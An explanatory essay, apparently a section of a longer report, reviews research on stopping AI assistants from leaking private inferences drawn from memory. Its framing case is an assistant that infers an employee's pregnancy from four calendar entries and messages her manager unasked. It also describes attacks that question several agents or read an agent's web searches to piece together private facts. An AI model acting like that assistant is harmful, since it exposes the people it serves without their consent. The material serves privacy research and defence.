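Maya's company could have stopped the message to her manager when the assistant recorded her four entries, when it combined them, or when it wrote the message. Researchers have built limits for each stage and measured some of them. Many of these limits check one record or one message at a time, so they are poorly suited to four records that mean little separately.

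### Filtering what the agent records

The General User Model from Shaikh and colleagues has an audit module that checks each observation before the system draws conclusions from it. Suppose a computer science professor types a banking password. The module retrieves stored statements that he is careful with credentials and discusses money only with his spouse. A language model then answers questions based on contextual integrity: whether he is disclosing anything new, what type of data it is, whom it concerns, who receives it, and whether the system should have it. In this case the system should not have the password, so the module blocks the observation.

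The 18 people who fed their email into the system could flag any statement that violated their privacy preferences. They flagged 7 of the 180 they saw from the full version, or about 4%. At that rate, a store of 1,000 statements would contain about 39 that the user objected to. The researchers did not compare this with a version that had no audit module, so the module's effect on the rate is unknown. They also did not count the useful observations it blocked.

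One of the five people who ran Gumbo, the assistant built on this model, was uncomfortable that it had saved inferences about sensitive topics. Gumbo's module allowed this because the participant discussed those topics with other people. The participant thought the module should apply a stricter standard than a user's own habits suggest, and that users should be able to check its decisions.

The same assumption would not protect Maya. She told her colleagues that she was skipping the trip, so a module that learned from her habits would let that entry through, and probably the other three.

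Another way to limit storage is to keep summaries instead of full messages. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, a study published by the business software company Workday, tested this by planting random codes in long chat histories and then trying to make an agent repeat them. With Google's Gemma 3 12B model, the attempts recovered 73% of the codes when the agent's memory held full messages and 29% when it held only key personal facts. The share of questions about the user that the agent answered correctly fell only from 57% to 52%.

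That easy protection may not extend to personal facts. A summary of such facts leaves out a random code, but it would probably keep "dropped out of the wine tasting."

A system can also filter records when the agent retrieves them. *HEAMS* (2026), a comparison of agent memory systems, tested a rule under which a language model checks each retrieved memory and passes on sensitive information only when the task clearly requires it. This greatly reduced leaks but made the agent slightly less helpful. The rule would withhold nothing in Maya's case, because none of her four entries is sensitive by itself.

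### Separate memories for separate settings

A memory system can keep parts of a user's life apart, as people do themselves. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* tested a light version of this, in which software sorts a user's memories under headings such as health, employment and finance before the model reads them. The best variant, which could also add new headings, reduced the rate at which facts from one part of life affected answers about another. Across seven models, the rate fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points, from about 56%. The models also became slightly better at using relevant memories.

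The improvement is small because the model still reads everything. When the researchers showed the model only the memories most similar to the question, leaks fell to 24.4%, but the models failed to use a relevant memory properly in 71.3% of cases, up from 23.3%. Headings also work badly for facts that belong under several of them, such as Maya's wine tasting, which was both a social event and a work event.

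Separate stores for separate people are a stronger barrier. *PiSAs* (2026) tested groups of agents that work for different users. The agents made information visible where it should not have been at a rate of 11.0% without memory, 10.1% with private stores, and 36.5% with both private and shared stores. The agents with both kinds of store also scored 65.5% for task completeness, compared with 58.9% without memory, so companies may be tempted to accept the leaks.

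Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule that allows some sharing. Each record carries an audience, which is the list of people who were present when the agent learned it. The agent may use the record in a later conversation only if everyone present is on that list:

$$V(C) \subseteq \text{Aud}(m)$$

Here $V(C)$ is the set of people in conversation $C$, and $\text{Aud}(m)$ is the audience of record $m$. When the agent talks to Bob alone, it can use what it learned in a group chat with Alice and Bob, but not what Alice told it privately. When it can't tell who is present, it uses only public records.

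*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) extends the rule to conclusions. If a conclusion is drawn from several records that the system can't separate, its audience contains only the people on every record's list. In a test with 10,000 invented histories, its method put no forbidden records into any of 200,000 prompts, while ordinary retrieval put them into 82% of its prompts. The zero follows from the design, because the software removes forbidden records before the model runs.

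Surprisingly, the rule retrieved more of the records people were entitled to see than ordinary retrieval did, because records about others no longer took up places in the results. One drawback is that if two people learn the same fact in separate conversations, the agent won't mention it when both are present. The earlier system also showed summaries of people and organisations only to the agent's owner, because it could not tell which audience each part of a summary came from.

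Suppose Maya told only the organiser that she was skipping the wine tasting. The assistant could not send her manager any conclusion that used this fact. It could still use the other three facts if the manager had been present for them. With the invented figures from earlier, those three give a 53% chance. If the manager had been present for all four, the rule would allow the whole message. Liu sets aside the norms about what people in the same audience may do with what they know.

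The rule also counts the agent's owner as part of every audience. That makes sense for a personal assistant, but if an employer owns the assistant, the rule hides nothing from the employer.

This approach is an example of information-flow control, in which software labels data, passes the labels on to anything made from the data, and restricts where labelled data may go. Among the mechanisms they surveyed, Lahjouji and Colaco found that only information-flow control addressed both leaks from combined facts and leaks from inferences across sessions.

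### Expiry, and deletion that reaches conclusions

An assistant can't combine entries that no longer exist. The wine tasting entry is useless the day after the event, and the moved meetings matter only until they have taken place. If each of Maya's entries expired when it had served its purpose, and the store never held more than two at once, the chance of pregnancy inferred from them would never pass 27%. Little is lost when calendar entries expire, but expiry is a bigger drawback for an assistant that people want to remember what they said last year.

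The General User Model keeps old statements in its store, and its decay scores only push them down the search results. Conclusions can also outlast the records behind them. In the ice cream example, the two original statements had decay scores of 4 and 2, while the merged claim about the user's character had a score of 1, which means it fades most slowly under the paper's formula. A safer rule would make a conclusion expire no later than the first of its sources to expire.

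Chen and colleagues also tested whether information survives after a user asks a system to forget it. In 50 chat histories, they deleted the planted code in several ways and then tried to recover it. Deleting only the original message left the code recoverable from a summary in about 20% of cases, which was no better than deleting nothing. Rewriting the summary from the cleaned text, deleting the summary, and replacing the code with a redaction mark each reduced this to zero.

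The sample was small, and an exact code is easy to search for. A summary might paraphrase Maya's "not for me until the summer" in words that no search would match. In their survey *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026) warn that deleting a record leaves behind whatever the agent has derived from it, and that those derived items are hard to find without information about their origins.

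Rewriting works for a code because nothing else in the text implies it. It works less well for a conclusion with several sources. If Maya deleted the wine tasting entry and the system recalculated, it would write the conclusion back into memory at 53%. The system would have to delete the conclusion and not draw it again. Even perfect deletion would not have stopped the message, because Maya had no reason to delete anything before the assistant sent it.

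### Bars on listed conclusions

A company can forbid its assistant to infer listed traits, such as health, religion and pregnancy. OpenAI and Google have both made such promises for consumer products. The ban works when the assistant would otherwise name the trait.

A bar on sensitive labels works badly for proxies, which are other labels that pick out nearly the same people. In the invented company of 10,000 employees, the assistant flagged 78 people, of whom 54 were pregnant. If a bar made the assistant relabel the same 78 people as "possible long absence", 69% of them would still be pregnant, and a manager who gave them less important work would still mostly be disadvantaging pregnant employees.

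Before it introduces the assistant, the company could test for proxies by creating pairs of invented employees whose records differ only in hints of pregnancy and checking whether the assistant treats the two differently. This requires no real health data, but it covers only the hints the testers think of.

Barring a use of information is more reliable than barring the inference of a trait. If the assistant is not allowed to predict any individual's absence, it can't send the message about Maya, whatever reason it infers. The manager would also lose early warnings about harmless absences, such as those for courses, and would have to ask people about their plans. That seems acceptable at work. The rule would suit a personal assistant less well, because its user may want it to predict when they will be busy.

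### Links from conclusions to evidence

The General User Model stores each statement with the observations behind it and the model's written reasoning. Such links, which the Reflective Layer also had, help people spot mistakes. They also let software find every conclusion that used a record when someone asks for that record to be deleted, and work out which people were present for all of a conclusion's sources.

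Letting people inspect an agent's evidence and reasoning also has drawbacks. The evidence can't expire quickly if people are to inspect it. The written reasoning is a model's output and may be wrong. Some people also don't want to see the results. Gumbo's users could easily explain factual statements by pointing to a website or a message, but had more trouble with judgements about their values or skills. One said they would hide the statements about ability even if they were true.

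The choice of who can open the links matters most for Maya. If her manager could open the evidence behind "may be going on leave", the manager would see all four entries together and could draw the conclusion without the assistant. If Maya could open the evidence before anyone else heard the conclusion, she could delete the conclusion or explain that she was taking a course.

### Limiting what a series of answers can reveal

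An outsider can work out a user's trait from many answers even when none of them states it, as Li's team showed with UMPeek. *DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory interface that limits what a series of answers can reveal. In its example, a meal-planning app asks a user's assistant for advice. Ordinarily, the model that writes the advice would read the user's records, including any that suggest diabetes.

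In DP-MemView, a trusted program reads the records and picks an instruction from a fixed public menu, such as "give advice that takes blood sugar into account" or "give general advice". The writing model receives only that instruction. The program favours useful instructions but picks partly at random, so no single choice proves what the records contain.

Each choice uses part of a privacy budget for every protected trait whose records the program read. Privacy losses add up under differential privacy, so the program keeps a running total for each trait. If a choice would exceed a trait's budget, the program gives the general instruction instead.

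The guarantee compares a memory whose records point to the trait with an otherwise identical memory whose records don't. If the total budget for the trait is $B$, then however many questions the app asks, and whatever else it knows,

$$e^{-B} \le \frac{\text{odds after all the answers}}{\text{odds before the first answer}} \le e^{B}$$

The answers can't multiply or divide anyone's odds by more than $e^B$. The researchers mainly tested $B = 2$, which allows a factor of about 7.4. At that budget, the answers could raise the estimated chance that Maya is pregnant from 4% to at most 24%. A budget of 1 would cap it at 10%, while a budget of 4 would allow 69%, as much as her four facts revealed together. A promise of differential privacy therefore means little unless the company also publishes the budget.

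The team tested the interface on 320 pairs of invented memories that differed only in the records pointing to a trait. After 16 ordinary questions, a classifier tried to identify which of the two memories the answers were based on. A detection score of 0.5 means it did no better than chance. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B.

| What the writing model received | Detection score | Useful personalisation | Overall quality |
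|---|---|---|---|
| All relevant records | 0.842 | 0.521 | 0.775 |
| Only records suited to the task | 0.832 | 0.524 | 0.772 |
| All relevant records, with a filter on the answers | 0.793 | 0.517 | 0.786 |
| Records with sensitive items masked | 0.500 | 0.386 | 0.846 |
| A general instruction only | 0.500 | 0.426 | 0.877 |
| DP-MemView | 0.490 | 0.506 | 0.877 |

Filtering the finished answers barely helped, because the records the model had read shaped its advice in ways the filter did not catch. Masking hid the trait but removed much of the personalisation. DP-MemView kept most of the personalisation, but it sometimes gave trait-specific advice to users whose records did not support it. The models that wrote the answers were small (7 to 9 billion parameters), and the questions suited a fixed menu, whereas a general assistant would get many questions that no menu covers.

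The guarantee also covers only the records that the company has identified in advance as able to imply the trait, alone or in combination. In Maya's case, someone would have had to decide beforehand that a declined wine tasting belongs with the pregnancy records.

Protecting each record separately would avoid that list but give much weaker protection. Lin and colleagues explain that the privacy loss for a fact grows with the number of records it is spread over. If each of Maya's four records has a budget of 1, the budget for the pregnancy is 4.

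Even with a complete list, a menu can't include an exact date, so the assistant could not tell the manager that the handover ends in February. DP-MemView is better suited to a personal assistant that deals with outside apps than to one that arranges work among colleagues.

### Checking each message

Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, which applies contextual integrity to an agent's messages. A language model lists each flow of information by sender, recipient, subject, type and transmission principle. It then marks each flow "allow" or "withhold" and gives a reason. A company can add its own rules, such as keeping phone numbers private. In Microsoft's illustration, the agent may send a résumé but not the Social Security number it found in the same mailbox.

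On the PrivacyLens benchmark, PrivacyChecker reduced leaks from 33.06% to 8.32% with GPT-4o, and from 36.08% to 7.30% with DeepSeek-R1, and the agents could still complete their tasks. Microsoft built a live version of the benchmark in which agents used real tools such as Gmail. In workflows with two tools, OpenAI's o3 model leaked in 24.3% of cases when it had only a general instruction to be discreet, and in 6.7% with PrivacyChecker. With three tools, the figures were 28.6% and 16.7%, so the check was less effective in the more complicated workflows.

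Microsoft's researchers also tried to build this judgement into the model. They first prompted it to reason about which details the task needed. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for completing tasks with appropriate information and penalised it for inappropriate disclosure. An external language model scored its helpfulness out of 3.

| Model | Leaks: original | Leaks: reasoning prompt | Leaks: trained | Helpfulness: original | Helpfulness: reasoning prompt | Helpfulness: trained |
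|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.30 |

Training reduced leaks in three of the four models without making them much less helpful, but those three still leaked in about a third of cases. Training did not help Llama, which leaked least before training and was also the least helpful.

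A checker reading "Maya may be going on leave, so consider planning cover" would probably classify it as staffing information for a manager and allow it. It would be more likely to stop the message if it also had the links to the evidence, which would show that Maya hasn't announced any leave and that the assistant inferred it from four unrelated records. These facts change the transmission principle. The check would still miss hints that a model doesn't recognise as hints, like those that got past the privacy prompt in InferPriv.

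### Web searches that add up

Checking messages one at a time also misses what several messages reveal together. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studies this in research agents that read a company's private documents and search the public web. The attacker, who could be the search provider, sees the searches but not the documents or the agent's answers.

The benchmark has 1,001 tasks, each a chain of questions in which one answer is needed for the next. In one example, a private document shows that online traffic at the shop Lee's Market grew by 15% in 2020. The agent must then find the year when Instagram's content share was 15%. It searches the web twice for Lee's Market's traffic growth, then once for the Instagram figure. Someone who sees all three searches can work out that the shop's traffic grew by 15%.

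A language model acting as the attacker tried to guess what the agent was researching, answer questions about the private documents, and state true facts about the company without being given questions. The researchers counted a privacy leak when an answer or statement fully or partly matched a private fact. All six models they tested leaked often.

A warning in the prompt greatly reduced leaks for Gemma 4 31B but hardly affected StepFun 3.5 Flash. For Qwen3-4B, it reduced leaks from 34.0% to 25.5%, mainly because the agent made fewer searches.

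The team then trained Qwen3-4B. Rewarding it only for good research made it search more and leak more. The privacy-aware version added a penalty from a small classifier that reads a list of searches and estimates the probability $P$ that they leak something private. For each new batch of searches $w$, the software calculates two costs:

$$c_{\text{direct}} = \max(0,\; P(w) - 0.5)$$

$$c_{\text{mosaic}} = \max\big(0,\; P(W) - \max(P(W \setminus w),\, 0.5)\big)$$

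$W$ is the recent searches including the new batch $w$, and $W \setminus w$ is the recent searches without it. The penalty is the larger of the two costs. Suppose the new batch alone has a leak probability of 0.3, the earlier searches have 0.4, and all of them together have 0.9. The direct cost is zero because the batch looks harmless on its own. The mosaic cost is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the training discourages the search that makes the combined set revealing.

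| Version of Qwen3-4B | Whole chain solved | Privacy leak |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained for research only | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained for research and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| The same, with all names removed from its searches | 52.6% | 1.1% |

The privacy-trained agent made more web searches than the original, 5.1 per chain compared with 3.8, but it named the company in only 16.8% of those searches, compared with 42.9% for the original. Fewer of its searches contained percentages.

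One model wrote the private questions, labelled the training data and judged the results, which could make the method look better than it is. When Claude Opus 4.7 took over as attacker and judge on 100 test chains, it found more leaks throughout, but the privacy training still reduced the leak rate from 52.0% to 14.3%. The documents came from only three company settings. The attacker also saw only one task at a time, so the results don't show what someone could learn from a year of searches.

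The method only partly fits Maya's case. She does need a penalty on the message that supplies the last piece needed to infer something private. But much of the improvement came from leaving the company's name out of the searches, which works because the search provider doesn't need to know who is asking. Leaving out the name usually won't work in a message to a manager about staff cover, because the manager has to know whose work needs covering.

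### Agents that each hold one piece

A company may, for example, give HR data to one agent and expense data to another, hoping to keep the two from being combined. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested whether someone could still combine such data by questioning each agent in turn.

In the paper's main example, one agent matches customer numbers to names, another holds purchase records, and a third holds insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three learns that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition. The attacker infers that he is monitoring himself for heart trouble, which none of the agents could have known from its own table.

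The study has 119 scenarios, with harmless combinations as well as sensitive ones, because an agent that refused everything would protect privacy perfectly. The researchers gave the attacking agent a correct plan for its questions, so the results approximate the worst case. They compared several ways of defending:

- In the simplest version, each agent reasons step by step about a question, knowing only its own data.
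- A stronger version also gives the agent a list of sensitive combinations and a history of past questions.
- In the "theory of mind" defence, the agent also estimates what the questioner already knows and may be trying to find out.
- In self-voting, one agent judges the same question several times and refuses if any of its votes is a refusal.
- In the collaborative defence, called CoDef, the agents share their histories of questions and answers, though not their data, and vote. One vote against is enough to refuse.

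The first figure in each cell below is the share of sensitive combinations the defence blocked completely, and the second is the share of harmless combinations that still succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| With list and history | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Theory of mind | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
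| Self-voting | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| CoDef | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

Theory of mind blocked far more attacks than simple reasoning, but with Qwen and Gemini it also stopped many legitimate requests. CoDef blocked slightly fewer attacks than theory of mind but handled legitimate requests about as well as simple reasoning did. Patil and colleagues conclude that CoDef gives the best balance.

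The table supports that conclusion for Gemini but less clearly for the other models. With Qwen, self-voting did about as well as CoDef on average without any sharing, so some of CoDef's advantage may come from letting a single vote trigger a refusal. GPT-5 did nearly as well with only a list and a history as with either of the more elaborate defences. Stronger models may therefore need simpler defences, provided they can see what the questioner has already asked.

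These defences could stop a manager from learning Maya's condition by asking different agents a series of questions. But they rely on a list of sensitive combinations, and nobody would have listed meetings, a trip, a wine tasting and a handover. Two people could also split the questions between them, much as attackers on statistical databases combined permitted queries. And checking for suspicious questions would not have protected Maya, because the assistant spoke about her without being asked.

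### Telling the subject first

A company can also decide who hears a conclusion first, without judging whether it is sensitive. Under one such default, the assistant may share anything it concludes about a person only with that person. It would ask Maya whether she wanted to arrange cover from March, and she could ignore the suggestion, correct it, or send it on. This would have prevented the message to the manager, and it follows the usual norm that employees announce their own plans.

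The default has drawbacks. Maya may dislike learning that her employer's software has been drawing conclusions about her, and her team may get less warning. A client or an employee's spouse may have no account where the assistant could reach them, so it would have to keep conclusions about them to itself or, better, not draw them.

Security alerts need an exception, since a warning about stolen customer data should not go first to the suspected thief. The company could limit the exception to specific events, such as large transfers to private accounts, and send those alerts to security staff instead of the person's manager.

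Managers should also have no access to the agent's stored conclusions, whether through direct questions, rankings or unrequested messages. They could still receive totals, as long as each total covers enough people that nobody can work out one person's figure by subtraction. But the company's administrators may be able to open a store that managers can't. Shaikh's team recommends keeping a user model on the person's own computer or on infrastructure that person controls. In 2025, that was expensive. The team's trials ran on servers with 80-gigabyte graphics processors. Until employees' own machines can do this work, a company could at least log every time an administrator opens the conclusions about an employee, and tell that employee.

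### Why a filter on each item cannot handle aggregation

Suppose a company wants to keep the chance of a sensitive conclusion about Maya below 12%. None of her four facts raises it above that limit alone. If the chance starts at 4%, the facts together may multiply the odds by at most about 3.3. A filter that has no access to the other facts must give each one an equal share of that limit. With four independent facts, it can allow each to multiply the odds by only about 1.34, which would raise the chance from 4% to 5.3%. With forty, it can allow each to multiply the odds by only about 1.03, which would raise the chance from 4% to 4.1%.

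A filter that strict would block almost everything an assistant needs to know about someone's working life, while a looser one lets the total grow without limit as records accumulate. So no setting works for a memory that keeps growing, no matter how well the filter judges each record.

Yang and colleagues point out that when a system writes a record, the later records and tasks that would make it sensitive don't exist yet. A sensitive combination can form afterward, when the system merges several sessions into one record, updates an old record, or retrieves separate records for the same task. A check at only one of these points can miss combinations that form at the others.

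Limits that could handle aggregation therefore have to apply to combinations of records. For a workplace assistant, the most useful starting point is to separate records by purpose. The assistant can read Maya's calendar to find meeting times, but when it suggests people for a project, it should see only their skills and the availability they have stated. This matters because a model can combine records without writing down a conclusion, for example by leaving Maya off a list. Labels and links can't catch an unrecorded conclusion, but separation keeps the model from receiving the records it would need to combine.

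When the assistant writes down a conclusion that nobody told it, the software should treat that conclusion as a new fact with its own rules. The software would record whom the conclusion is about and which records it came from, give it no wider an audience than those records have, and send it to the subject first. If a source record is deleted or expires, the software could then use these links to remove the conclusion too. A separate check would review everything the assistant has already told each recipient, as the mosaic penalty in *MosaicLeaks* does with searches, to catch hints that build up across messages.

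For Maya, either separation by purpose or the rule about telling her first would have stopped the message, even if nobody had foreseen that a wine tasting could point to a pregnancy. The manager would still have had the handover date, but not the guess that she was pregnant.

This design would not stop a manager from opening all four records and drawing the conclusion alone. It would also make the assistant worse at noticing useful things that nobody had asked for. It remains a proposal because the researchers who proposed these limits tested them mostly one at a time, on invented users. Lin and colleagues caution that privacy guarantees for different parts of an agent don't automatically combine into a guarantee for the whole, so a company would have to test the complete system.
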